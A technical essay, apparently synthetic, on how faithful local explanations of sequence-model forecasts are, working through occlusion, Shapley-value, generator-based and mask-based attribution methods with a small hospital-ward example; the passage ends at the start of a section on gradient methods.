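# Faithfulness and presentation of local explanations for sequence-model forecasts

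## What is being explained, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

Hospitals, grid operators and shops use neural networks to predict quantities such as the number of beds in use tomorrow, electricity load next week, or the chance that a patient gets worse overnight. These networks are sequence models, which take in past values in time order and whose output depends on that order. The people who act on the predictions often know their work very well but know little about the model. A ward manager who sees a forecast of 38 patients will want to know why the model predicted 38. The usual answer is a local explanation, which explains why the model gave this one forecast rather than how it behaves in general.

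It is much harder to know whether an explanation of a forecast matches what the model computed than to produce one, because a false explanation can look just as convincing as a true one.

### The forecaster, its window and its horizon

The word *forecaster* stands for the trained sequence model whose forecast someone wants explained. To make one forecast it reads a *window*, a stretch of past values, and it predicts values for a *horizon*, a number of future steps. Many windows hold several parallel series, or *channels*, such as heart rate and temperature. *NVExplain* (2026), which proposes an explanation method for forecasters, writes the set-up as a function

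$$f: \mathbb{R}^{C \times L} \to \mathbb{R}^{C \times H}$$

where C is the number of channels, L the number of past steps and H the number of future steps. A hospital that records three channels every hour, feeds in two days and wants the day ahead therefore puts 144 numbers into the forecaster and gets 72 out.

Recurrent networks process the window one step at a time, updating a summary as they go, so an early value can affect the forecast only through what remains in that summary. Transformers process the whole window at once and mix information between positions using attention, which computes how much weight each position gives to every other. Many transformers first cut the series into patches, short runs of neighbouring steps that enter the network as one unit.

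Developers now also train forecasters once, on very large collections of series, and release them for use on new series without further training. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such transformer, which has 120 million parameters, takes up to 8,192 past steps as input and predicts up to 1,024 future ones. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) lists Google's TimesFM 2.5 as having 200 million parameters and an input window of up to 16,384 steps. TimesFM 2.5 forecasts each series from its own history alone. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) announced its successor, a 330-million-parameter transformer that handles several channels together and predicts the whole horizon in a single pass.

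Pretraining makes forecasts harder to explain. Chronos-2 has not been trained on this particular ward, so it infers how the channels relate from the window itself when it forecasts. A count from three weeks ago may then matter because its size carries forward, or because it is one of the points from which the model infers that admissions lead occupancy by a day. A single score for that count will not separate the two reasons.

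Testing a model of this size from outside can show where it forecasts badly, but may not show why. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) ran TimesFM-3 and classical statistical methods on 7,200 series that they had generated themselves, which let them map where TimesFM-3 did well and where it did badly. In later checks at longer horizons, for example, the pretrained models they ran predicted a decline on a curve that levels off. The researchers could not establish why, because the parameters have no individual meaning and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. They therefore present their explanations of the behaviour as interpretations.

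### A ward with three counts

A constructed example, with no real hospital or trained model behind it, is small enough to check by hand. A ward has 40 beds. It had 20 patients on Monday, 22 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. The forecaster predicts Thursday's count with the formula

$$\text{Thursday} = \text{Wednesday} + \max(0,\ \text{Wednesday} - \text{Tuesday})$$

which gives 30 + 8 = 38. In words: take the latest count and, if it went up since the day before, add the same rise again. The window is three days long with one channel, and the horizon is one step.

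Monday's count is in the window, but the formula doesn't use it, so the forecast is 38 whether that count is 5 or 40. One more patient on Wednesday raises the forecast by two, because Wednesday's count is both the starting level and the end of the rise. One more patient on Tuesday lowers the forecast by one, because the rise gets smaller. Few people would guess Tuesday's effect from a chart of the three counts.

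### Fixing the target

The question "why this forecast?" is too vague to compute an answer to when the forecast has 72 values. In *PAX-TS*, Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025) start from questions users ask in practice, such as "Why is the forecast of productivity at 15:00 so low?", and note that the well-known explanation methods were developed around classifiers, which output a single label. They therefore define a "property of interest", a function that takes the whole forecast and returns one number, such as the value at one step, the maximum or the trend. The explanation then concerns only that number.

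The simplest target is one future step. *shapr* (2025), a software package, treats a simple forecast of length *h* as *h* separate outputs to explain. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) compute a score for every pair of input and output values, arguing that an input's influence can grow or fade across the horizon. Their weather data has 14 channels and 24 past hours, or 336 input values, so one forecast of temperature for the next 24 hours comes with 336 × 24 = 8,064 scores, so many that a person can only look at averages.

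A planner who buys electricity for the week may care about the sum over the horizon instead. Effects on individual days can cancel out in that sum. For example, an input that raises Thursday's forecast by five and lowers Friday's by five has no effect on the total.

An explanation can also depend on which quantile of the forecast it explains. TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and Chronos-2 extends the range to the 1st and 99th. Someone worried about running out of beds should look at a high percentile. A turbulent fortnight in the input window might widen the forecast's spread and raise the 90th percentile without changing the median. An explanation of the median would then correctly give that fortnight a score near zero, but it would be useless to the person worried about beds.

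A risk score can also be explained on either of two scales, log-odds or probability. An input that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a patient's risk from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. How important the input looks therefore depends on the scale and, for probability, on how high the patient's risk already was.

People who ask about a number often want to know why it differs from another one. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) formalises this case for system metrics, where the reference is typically the value an hour or a week earlier. In the ward example, the explanation depends on the reference. If the manager asks why the forecast is 38 rather than 30, the number one gets by carrying Wednesday forward, the answer is the eight-patient rise since Tuesday. If the manager asks why it is higher than yesterday's forecast, the answer also involves Monday. On Tuesday the same formula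 gave 22 + (22 − 20) = 24 for Wednesday, where the 20 is Monday's count. Monday therefore has a share in the gap of 14 between the two forecasts, even though it has none in the 38.

An explanation can also target the forecast's error, which is easy to confuse with the forecast itself. TempShap's main version scores each input by how much it reduces the squared error, which requires knowing the actual outcome. Zhao and colleagues say that this is retrospective and does not explain why the forecaster made the prediction. Suppose Thursday's actual count is 31. Adding the rise increased the forecast from 30 to 38, a contribution of +8, and increased the squared error from 1 to 49. The rise therefore contributed positively to the forecast while making it much less accurate. If a chart does not state its target, readers cannot tell which of these effects it shows.

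### What time adds

Some of the difficulty arises with any table of numbers, but time makes it worse, mainly because neighbouring values are similar. A ward that is busy on Monday is usually busy on Tuesday too, so it is unclear whether Monday deserves any credit for Thursday's forecast.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe two ways of answering. One is to change Monday's count alone and watch the forecast, which gives Monday no credit. The other is to ask how the expected forecast shifts on learning Monday's count, with the other days left to vary as they usually do. A busy Monday makes a busy Wednesday more likely, so Monday gets some credit. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they reach different choices in their two real-data cases, credit risk and biological discovery. The first method is the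 right one for explaining what the forecaster computed, but it can miss inputs that the forecaster uses. If a forecaster takes the larger of two nearly identical sensor readings, removing either one changes almost nothing, so a test that removes one input at a time will give both a score near zero.

The forecast also depends on the order of the values. Reversing the three ward counts to 30, 22, 20 changes the forecast from 38 to 20.

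A value can also matter in different ways. Wednesday's 30 counts as a level and as the end of a rise. In a forecaster with a weekly cycle, it could also count as a departure from the usual Wednesday, though 30 may be normal if planned operations always fill the ward midweek. The forecaster in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets aside each channel's level, scale and recurring seasonal pattern, and the explanation covers only the deviations that remain. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) assigns credit directly to such properties, and found level and scale important in a model that classifies human movement and trend important in one for machine maintenance. *ConceptTS* (2026) adds that the evidence may lie in an event, its duration or an interaction among channels. *CoLaX* (2026), which deals with classification,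 reports a general move from scoring single points to scoring subsequences and patterns.

There is a good reason for that move, since one number per cell can show that Wednesday mattered but not that it mattered twice. Rescaling inside the forecaster makes these numbers even harder to interpret. Chronos-2 normalises each series by statistics of its own history, so changing one old value shifts the rescaled versions of all the others.

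### Attributions and fill values

A local explanation can be a sentence, a chart or an altered input window that would have produced a different forecast. Much of the research concerns *attributions*, which give each input a number for its share in the forecast. Many attribution methods compute that number by treating the input as absent. Most forecasting models need a complete window, so these methods replace the absent input with a *fill value*, also called a baseline or reference.

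If Wednesday's 30 is replaced with 0, the ward's forecast drops from 38 to 0, so Wednesday seems to account for all 38 patients. If it is replaced with 22, as though nothing had changed since Tuesday, the forecast drops to 22, so Wednesday accounts for 16. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they compare Wednesday with different replacement values, and 0 would mean an empty ward. Zheng and colleagues object to raw zeros as implausible, and reset a removed stretch to the usual seasonal pattern at the window's current level. Zhao and colleagues use each channel's average over the training data instead.

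### Faithful and plausible

"Occupancy has been climbing since Monday" is the wrong explanation of the forecast of 38, because the forecaster never used Monday's count. The counts did climb, and a nurse who looked at 20, 22, 30 would probably accept the explanation.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. The definitions were written for language models but do not depend on text. The Monday explanation is plausible but unfaithful. "Thirty now, plus the eight gained since Tuesday" is both faithful and plausible. "A busier Tuesday would have lowered the forecast" is faithful but implausible, because it sounds like a mistake.

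Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations the most dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to distrust it. The follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

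Asking staff whether an explanation makes sense therefore does not test its faithfulness. People who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking highlights and their performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

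Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what counts as the model's process. The ward formula can also be written as max(Wednesday, 2 × Wednesday − Tuesday). This version gives the same Thursday for every possible window, but it has no separate step that works out the rise, so "the eight gained since Tuesday" might be faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. Jacovi and Goldberg found that part of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that explains the two versions differently is unfaithful. They leave the merits of the assumption for later debate. Someone who cares about intermediate steps will reject it, and will need evidence from inside the network as well as from its inputs and outputs.

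If a forecaster were a one-line formula, anyone could check whether an explanation of it was faithful by reading the formula. Nobody can do this for a model with 120 million parameters, so researchers use indirect numerical tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness and can reach conclusions that vary across tasks and models, and it calls validation an open problem. The problem applies equally to built-in explanations, which people read off a part of the forecaster itself, such as its attention weights, and to post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a model's "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs to be checked.

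They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it always loses something. "Because there were 30 patients on Wednesday" gives the most important input but leaves out the rise. It is still much better than the Monday story, and may be good enough for some purposes.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong forecast

Faithfulness does not depend on the forecast being right. If Thursday's count is 31, the forecaster was seven too high, but "thirty plus the eight gained since Tuesday" is still a faithful account of how it reached 38. The account is also useful because it shows where the error came from. If Thursday's count is 38, the Monday story is no more faithful than before. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an evaluation should treat wrong predictions the same way as correct ones and should not rely on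 human-provided answers.

Real-world causes are also a separate matter. I expect most misreadings by staff to concern these causes, and the literature already records such misreadings.

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who give a ranked list of influential variables to decision-makers, who read it as a list of causes and want to know what would happen if they intervened. Suppose the eight extra patients came on Wednesday because a neighbouring ward closed for repairs. The closure caused the rise, but it is not in the window. Or suppose the manager transfers one patient out before the Wednesday count, and the forecast falls by two although the ward has only one patient fewer.

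*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes suppressor variables, inputs that have no statistical association with the outcome and help a model only by removing irrelevant variation from other inputs. For example, the ward's midday headcount might include day-surgery patients who go home by evening, while a second channel records how many there are. A good forecaster would subtract the second channel from the first. A faithful attribution would then give day surgery a large negative share in tomorrow's forecast, even though day surgery has no bearing on tomorrow's occupancy. The paper concludes that experts cannot straightforwardly use such attributions to check whether a model is sound, and that changing a suppressor to get a more desirable forecast need not change the real outcome. A manager who booked more day surgery because of its negative share would not free up any beds,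 and the forecast would not change either, because the forecaster subtracts those patients from the headcount.

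## Attribution by removing inputs: occlusion, Shapley values and learned masks

One can test whether a forecaster used a value by removing it from the input window, rerunning the forecaster and checking whether the forecast changes. A family of attribution methods works this way. They differ mainly in which values they remove together and what they replace them with.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input at a time with a fill value, runs the forecaster on the altered window, and scores the input as the original forecast minus the new one. In the ward example, with a fill value of 0, Wednesday again scores the full 38. Replacing Tuesday's 22 makes the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday 30 patients instead of eight, so the forecast increases from 38 to 60 and Tuesday scores −22. Monday scores 0.

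Occlusion takes little compute and needs no access to the forecaster's internals. The hospital window of 144 numbers takes 145 runs, one for each number and one for the original forecast. But the scores don't have to add up to any fixed total. For the ward, they add up to 16, while the forecast is 38. Occlusion also misses inputs that can substitute for each other, like the two nearly identical sensors mentioned earlier. In a time series, many values have a substitute one step away.

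Some versions of occlusion draw the fill value at random. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) tested one that draws from a uniform distribution and added another that draws from the values the channel took elsewhere in the data. They added the second to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the forecaster's training data and for which its output may mean little. It only partly avoids them. On simulated series with linear trends, its scores were noisy because many of the drawn values were unlikely for the series being explained.

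### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the payout of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them in a general explanation method called SHAP, in which the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payout.

The idea is to start from a window in which every input has its fill value, and then to put the real values back one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the forecast at the moment it comes back. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders. As a formula:

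$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n inputs, and v(S) is the forecast when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have fill values. The term in brackets is the change in the forecast from restoring input i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

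Monday never affects the ward's forecast, so its Shapley value is 0 and four forecasts are enough for the other two days:

| Real values kept | Forecast with fill value 0 | Forecast with fill value 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 24 |
| Tuesday only | 0 | 26 |
| Wednesday only | 60 | 36 |
| Both | 38 | 38 |

With a fill value of 0, restoring Wednesday first raises the forecast from 0 to 60, and restoring Tuesday then lowers it to 38. Restoring Tuesday first leaves the forecast at 0, and restoring Wednesday then raises it to 38. Wednesday's average contribution is (60 + 38) / 2 = +49, and Tuesday's is (−22 + 0) / 2 = −11.

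These contributions add up to 38, the real forecast minus the all-filled forecast. The sum always equals this difference because, in every order, the changes start at the all-filled forecast and end at the real one. Shapley values also handle redundant inputs better than occlusion does. Suppose two sensors both read 10, the forecaster outputs the larger reading, and the fill value is 0. Occlusion scores both sensors at 0, while each gets a Shapley value of 5.

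Averaging can give a day a value that does not match the effect of any change to the window. Tuesday's count takes 22 patients off the forecast, but only when Wednesday's count is also there. The method splits this joint effect equally, taking 11 patients off each day's value. Wednesday's value of +49 is therefore the midpoint between 60 and 38, and a ward manager could not reproduce it by altering Wednesday's count.

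Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per input, Shapley values are the only ones with three properties. The numbers plus a constant for the all-filled window add up to the forecast, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. The theorem holds for a given way of representing absent inputs and provides no basis for choosing one, though people sometimes take it as a reason to trust the numbers.

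### The fill-value problem

If the fill value is instead 24, the mean of the three counts, the contributions are +12 for Wednesday and +2 for Tuesday (right-hand column of the table), which sum to 38 − 24 = 14. Tuesday's contribution changes from −11 to +2, although the forecaster and the window are the same.

Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model with independent inputs shows why. Each contribution is the input's weight times its distance from the average. The ward formula is 2 × Wednesday − Tuesday when Wednesday's count is at least as high as Tuesday's, as it is in all four windows in the right-hand column. So Wednesday gets 2 × (30 − 24) = 12 and Tuesday gets −1 × (22 − 24) = 2. A busier Tuesday lowers the forecast in both calculations, but Tuesday's contribution changes sign because 22 is more than 0 and less than the average of 24. Occlusion also gives +12 and +2 here, because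 where the model is linear, the effect of removing one input doesn't depend on which others are present.

The first set of numbers explains why the forecast is 38 rather than 0, and the second why it is 38 rather than 24. Filling with zeros can also create unrealistic inputs. Removing Tuesday produces the window 20, 0, 30 and a forecast of 60 patients in a 40-bed ward. The one-line formula is still predictable on such a window, but a neural network trained on real wards would have had no examples of a ward that empties overnight and refills the next day, so its output could be anything. That output would still go into the average, as the 60 goes into Wednesday's +49.

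Filling with an average value avoids such impossible windows but can still surprise people. Suppose the ward's average over the training data is 32. Wednesday then gets −3 and Tuesday +9, which sum to 38 − 32 = 6. Wednesday's 30 lowers the forecast because it is slightly below average, but nearly everyone who sees the chart of 20, 22, 30 will think the explanation is wrong.

Some inputs have no sensible neutral value. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from electricity forecasting. If the fill value for the holiday channel is "not a holiday", that channel gets a contribution of exactly zero on every ordinary day, because replacing the input changes nothing. A day-of-week channel has no neutral sequence, and a constant fill value would mean seven Mondays in a row. Drawing each fill value separately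 at random from past data can put Friday noon right after Monday midnight, or a temperature of 30 °C in winter.

### KernelSHAP and the number of subsets

The ward has three inputs, so it has eight subsets. Each added input doubles the count, and the 144-number hospital window has 2^144 subsets, about 2 × 10^43. No one can run a forecaster that many times, so in practice Shapley values are estimates.

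KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It draws a sample of subsets, runs the forecaster on each, and fits a surrogate that adds up one number per input that is present. The regression weights each subset z of n inputs by

$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where |z| is the number of inputs with their real values. With ten inputs, a subset that keeps one input (or removes only one) counts 70 times as much as a subset that keeps five. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full subset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, explains that KernelSHAP handles these two as hard constraints, so the surrogate matches the all-filled forecast and the real forecast exactly. If the regression covers every subset, its coefficients equal the Shapley values.

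For the ward with fill value 0, the fitted surrogate assigns contributions of 49 to Wednesday, −11 to Tuesday and 0 to Monday. When the window keeps only Wednesday, the surrogate predicts 49, but the forecaster outputs 60. The surrogate is off by 11 on four of the eight subsets because a sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce a joint effect. A chart of the three contributions does not show this error.

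KernelSHAP also assumes by default that inputs are independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through the expected output given the inputs that are present, which requires knowing how the absent inputs usually vary with the present ones. If the inputs are independent, one can instead draw the absent values from the data without looking at the others, and if the model is also linear, one can insert their averages. Neither condition holds here, because neighbouring counts on a ward are not independent and neural networks are not linear. Drawing more samples therefore brings the estimate closer to a value that may be the wrong target.

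Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Hertel and colleagues give an example with a forecaster that reads a week of hourly electricity load with weather and calendar channels, 2,184 inputs in all. They consider PermutationSHAP, a related estimator that restores the inputs in a few random orders. With ten orders, each run forwards and backwards, and 100 random draws for the absent values, a single explanation requires 4,368,000 runs of the forecaster, which took about eight minutes on their machine.

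### TimeSHAP

Bank fraud models often use recurrent networks and take even longer histories as input. Applying KernelSHAP only to the newest event would give that event all the credit and hide the contribution of earlier events, which the network carries forward in a running summary. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to the whole sequence, and was tested on a model that detects account takeover, in which a criminal gains access to someone's bank account.

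TimeSHAP computes attributions for channels, time steps and cells, replacing removed values with their channel's training average. For channel attributions, it keeps or removes a channel across the entire sequence. For time-step attributions, it keeps or removes all the channels of one event together. A cell attribution covers one channel at one event, such as the amount of the latest transaction.

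The time-step version needs a procedure for shortening long histories, since the median sequence in the study had 138.5 events. The procedure first cuts the sequence just before the newest event and treats the two parts as players. Two players have only four subsets, so their Shapley values can be computed exactly. If the older part's contribution is below a chosen tolerance, the procedure stops and that part is treated as a single input from then on. Otherwise, it moves the cut back one event and repeats the check. The number of checks grows linearly with sequence length.

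With a tolerance of 0.025 on a score between 0 and 1, pruning cut the median sequence length from 138.5 events to 14, which agrees with the paper's headline claim that sequences flagged as fraud can shrink to 10% of their length. The mean fell less, from 182.1 to 32.9, and the longest pruned sequence still had 1,130 events. Bento and colleagues allowed 32,000 sampled subsets per explanation, enough for an exact calculation on about 15 events. Pruning raised the share of sequences short enough for this from 10% to 58.3%. It also made the explanations more stable, reducing the standard deviation of the values relative to their mean from 1.71 to 0.98 over ten repeated runs. A ratio near 1 is still very noisy, and an analyst may read the value from a single run as a fact about one customer.

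To score cells, TimeSHAP keeps the old events in one group and finds the channels and events with large contributions. It scores separately only the cells where these channels and events cross, and puts the remaining cells into a few groups. In the paper's example, three important channels and two important events reduce the 600 cells in a grid of 60 events and 10 channels to 13 groups.

Across all flagged sequences, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average and the earlier events for 59%. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, however, the transaction under review contributed only 0.001. An event four steps earlier contributed 0.48, and it began a known fraud pattern of a changed account setting, a login and a transaction. The score was already high before the transaction under review arrived. Fraud analysts recognised the pattern, which makes the explanation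 plausible but does not test whether it is faithful.

The pruning rule uses the combined contribution of the older events, so an old event that adds 0.2 and another that subtracts 0.2 can cancel out and be grouped with the rest, without separate attributions. As Bento and colleagues acknowledge, a channel's TimeSHAP value can also be zero either because the model doesn't use the channel or because its real value equals the fill value. They found two channels with no contribution in any sequence, and both were constant in the raw data.

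### WindowSHAP

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) object to the premise that the oldest steps matter least. In anomaly detection, for example, the decisive stretch can lie anywhere. In *WindowSHAP*, they group neighbouring steps of each channel into blocks and compute one Shapley value per block throughout the sequence.

The simplest version cuts each channel into blocks of equal length. A sliding version moves one block along the sequence, compares its contents with the rest at every position, and averages the results for each step, which helps with steps near a boundary. The dynamic version starts with a whole channel as one block and splits any block whose contribution exceeds a threshold in half. It stops when no block exceeds the threshold or the number of blocks reaches a limit. On hospital records with 62 channels and 120 hourly steps, merging ten neighbouring steps cut computing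 time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP.

WindowSHAP gets a number for each step by dividing a block's value equally among its steps. In the ward example with fill value 0, a block of Tuesday and Wednesday gets 38, so each day gets 19. Tuesday's Shapley value was −11 when the days were treated separately, so the equal split gives Tuesday the wrong sign even though the block's total is right.

Nayebi and colleagues argue that grouping helps because neighbouring steps often get values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel and show that the stretch does not matter. This is reasonable if the opposite values are sampling noise. But any forecaster that responds to a rise must subtract one step from the next, and equal and opposite values then reflect a response to change that the explanation should report. Nayebi and colleagues also say that the block length and threshold need tuning, and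 that one threshold may not suit every forecast of the same model, nor one block length every channel.

### Training the forecaster to cope with gaps

Hertel and colleagues built SHAPformer, a transformer that can forecast from an incomplete input window. It removes an input by setting the attention weights on it to zero, so later layers receive nothing from it and no fill value is needed. During training, each group of inputs has a 50% chance of being hidden this way, and the network learns to forecast from the rest. Without this training, its output on an incomplete window could be arbitrary.

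SHAPformer's input groups are coarse, with one for each of the seven past days of load and one for each weather or calendar channel. For the electricity load data, that makes 13 groups and 8,192 subsets. SHAPformer evaluates all of them, so its values have no sampling error, and an explanation takes 0.6 seconds. The number of subsets doubles with each added group, so using thirty past days instead of seven would mean 36 groups and about 69 billion subsets. Training took between two and thirteen times as long as for the comparison networks. SHAPformer's forecast error was about 1% higher than an ordinary transformer's on the load data, and lower on electricity prices.

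The approach cannot explain a forecaster that is already in use, because it requires training a new one, which may work differently. On the load data, SHAPformer's attributions ranked past load highest, while sampled Shapley values for an ordinary transformer put more weight on the hour and the day of the week. Hertel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two models, though similarly accurate, had learned different things. The difference could also come from how each attribution method treats absent inputs, since the comparison changed both the model and the method.

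They claim that SHAPformer's explanations are true both to the model and to the data, two aims that Chen and colleagues had presented as conflicting. Hiding inputs during training does push the network to spread its reliance over correlated inputs, which brings the two aims closer. The evidence for the claim comes from one synthetic dataset, where the correct answers were themselves Shapley values of the data-generating process, and no such answers exist for the real data.

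For networks that accept windows of any length, one can also delete a step outright. Liu and Zhang (2022) do this in *REX* so that explanations can refer to order and distance. On the ward, deleting Tuesday would leave 20 and 30 as the last two counts and give a forecast of 40. The forecast changes partly because Tuesday's value is gone and partly because Monday's count has moved into Tuesday's place.

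### Generated replacements: FIT and WinIT

If a fixed fill value is unrealistic, a second model can generate a realistic one. FIT, the method that Tonekaboni and colleagues propose, does this for models that update a probability at every time step, such as a patient's risk of dying. It scores the newest observations by how well they account for the latest change in that probability:

$$I(x_S,t)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1})\bigr)-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\bigr)$$

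KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the size of the change in the model's output distribution when all the observations at time t arrive. The second is the difference that remains if only the channels in S arrive. To estimate the second term, FIT uses a generator trained on past series to draw plausible values for the other channels, given the history and the channels in S, and averages the model's output over the draws.

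As an invented example, suppose a patient's risk jumps from 10% to 60% in one hour. The first term is 0.75 (with natural logarithms). If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 50%, the remaining gap is 0.02 and heart rate scores 0.73. If the new temperature alone would have lowered the risk to 5%, temperature scores −0.39. A negative score means that the channel alone moves the output further from its final value, which does not necessarily mean a lower risk. If the risk had fallen sharply that hour, a channel that explained the fall would have had a positive score.

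FIT requires training the generator, then running the forecaster once per draw for every time step and every set of channels of interest. It attributes to an observation only the change at that observation's own time step, so it misses delayed effects, such as those of a drug that acts three hours after the dose. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that capturing delayed effects and gradual trends would require a generator that covers several steps.

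Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, provide one in their method WinIT. Removing a single old value often changes nothing, because later values of the same channel carry the same information. WinIT therefore removes the whole stretch from that value up to the moment of the forecast, then removes the same stretch without its first value, and takes the difference:

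$$I(S,a,b)=i(S)_a^b-i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

The term i(S) with limits a and b is the distance between the forecast made at time b and the average forecast after the generator replaces channel S's values from time a to time b. For the newest value, there is nothing to subtract.

In the ward example, a simple generator could repeat the last count before the gap. Replacing Tuesday and Wednesday gives 20, 20, 20 and a forecast of 20, which is 18 away from 38. Replacing only Wednesday gives 20, 22, 22 and a forecast of 22, which is 16 away. So Wednesday scores 16 and Tuesday scores 18 − 16 = 2. These scores are calculated from distances, so they do not show whether a day raised or lowered the forecast.

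In a simulation where a spike changed the output only after a delay, WinIT located the spike almost perfectly, while occlusion and FIT almost never did. For one forecast from three channels with a reach of ten steps, WinIT must replace 30 stretches, each with several generated samples. It does not score values beyond that reach. Its generator also fills each gap using only earlier values. If heart rate and blood pressure rose together during the removed stretch, the generated heart rate may stay flat while the real blood pressure rises, so the window is again unlike the training data.

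When a generator is good, an input the forecaster relies on can score zero. If planned operations always fill the ward on Wednesdays, the generator will predict 30 for Wednesday. Replacing the real 30 with a generated 30 doesn't change the forecast, so Wednesday scores zero, although the forecaster's arithmetic depends on it as much as before. Such scores measure what an observation added to what the past already implied. A clinician who wants to know what is new about a patient may want that, but it doesn't show which inputs the forecaster used.

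### Learned masks

Another way to avoid trying every subset is to search directly for one good subset. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes two forms of this search, which researchers first developed for images. The deletion game removes as little of the input as possible while changing the prediction as much as possible. The preservation game keeps as little of the input as possible while leaving the prediction unchanged. If two sensors are interchangeable, deletion has to remove both to change the prediction, but preservation can keep either one. The sensor that preservation drops will look irrelevant, even though the choice was arbitrary.

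Dynamask, from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, plays the preservation game on time series. It gives every value in the window a number m between 0 and 1. At 1 the value stays as it is, and lower numbers blend it with an average of its neighbours in time, μ:

$$\tilde{x}=m\,x+(1-m)\,\mu$$

The procedure then adjusts all the numbers together to minimise the squared difference between the original and new forecasts plus a penalty. The penalty pushes a chosen fraction of the mask towards 1 and the rest towards 0. Users can raise this fraction gradually to see inputs appear in order of importance.

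For forecasting, Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a version of μ that averages the current value with past ones. If the average includes one past day, the ward's replacement values are 21 for Tuesday and 26 for Wednesday. Suppose the mask may keep only one day in full. Keeping Wednesday gives 30 + 9 = 39, one away from the real forecast, while keeping Tuesday gives 26 + 4 = 30. The mask therefore keeps Wednesday. It leaves out Tuesday, even though the forecaster uses it, because only one day can be kept and Tuesday's replacement is close to its real value.

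Learning a mask takes a separate search for each forecast, with many forward and backward passes through the network. The search relies on gradients, so unlike TimeSHAP, it will not work with a service that returns only forecasts. The mask is also unsigned, so it does not show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast.

Replacing a value with a local average cannot show the effect of an input that stays constant. If a patient has had a temperature of 39 °C for two days, the average of the neighbouring values is also 39 °C, so the replacement changes nothing. The mask can then give temperature a value near 0 even if the forecaster raises the risk because of the fever. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024), which applies Dynamask to patient data, interprets a value near 0 to mean only that an average of the preceding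 steps could replace the current value. This is correct, but staff who see a pale cell on a heatmap will probably think that temperature did not matter. *CGS-Mask* (2023), another mask method, allows either a channel's overall average or a local one as the replacement. The steady fever would show up only if the average included periods or patients without fever.

The method in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, ExtremalMask, learns the replacement values together with the mask instead of using a fixed formula for them. This removes an arbitrary choice, but the learned values can produce the forecast by themselves. In the ward example, replacing Tuesday with 30 and Wednesday with 34 still gives a forecast of 34 + 4 = 38, even with every real value removed, so a mask fitted this way would score all three days at zero. Learned replacements therefore need a penalty to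 prevent this, and the scores depend on how strong that penalty is.

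## Attribution by gradients: saliency, integrated gradients and their adaptations to time

Occlusion and Shapley methods change the window, run the forecaster again and compare the forecasts. Someone with access to the network itself can instead compute the derivative of the forecast with respect to each number in the window, which measures how the forecast responds to that number. The software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives through all the layers, so it can compute these too.

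### The gradient as a sensitivity

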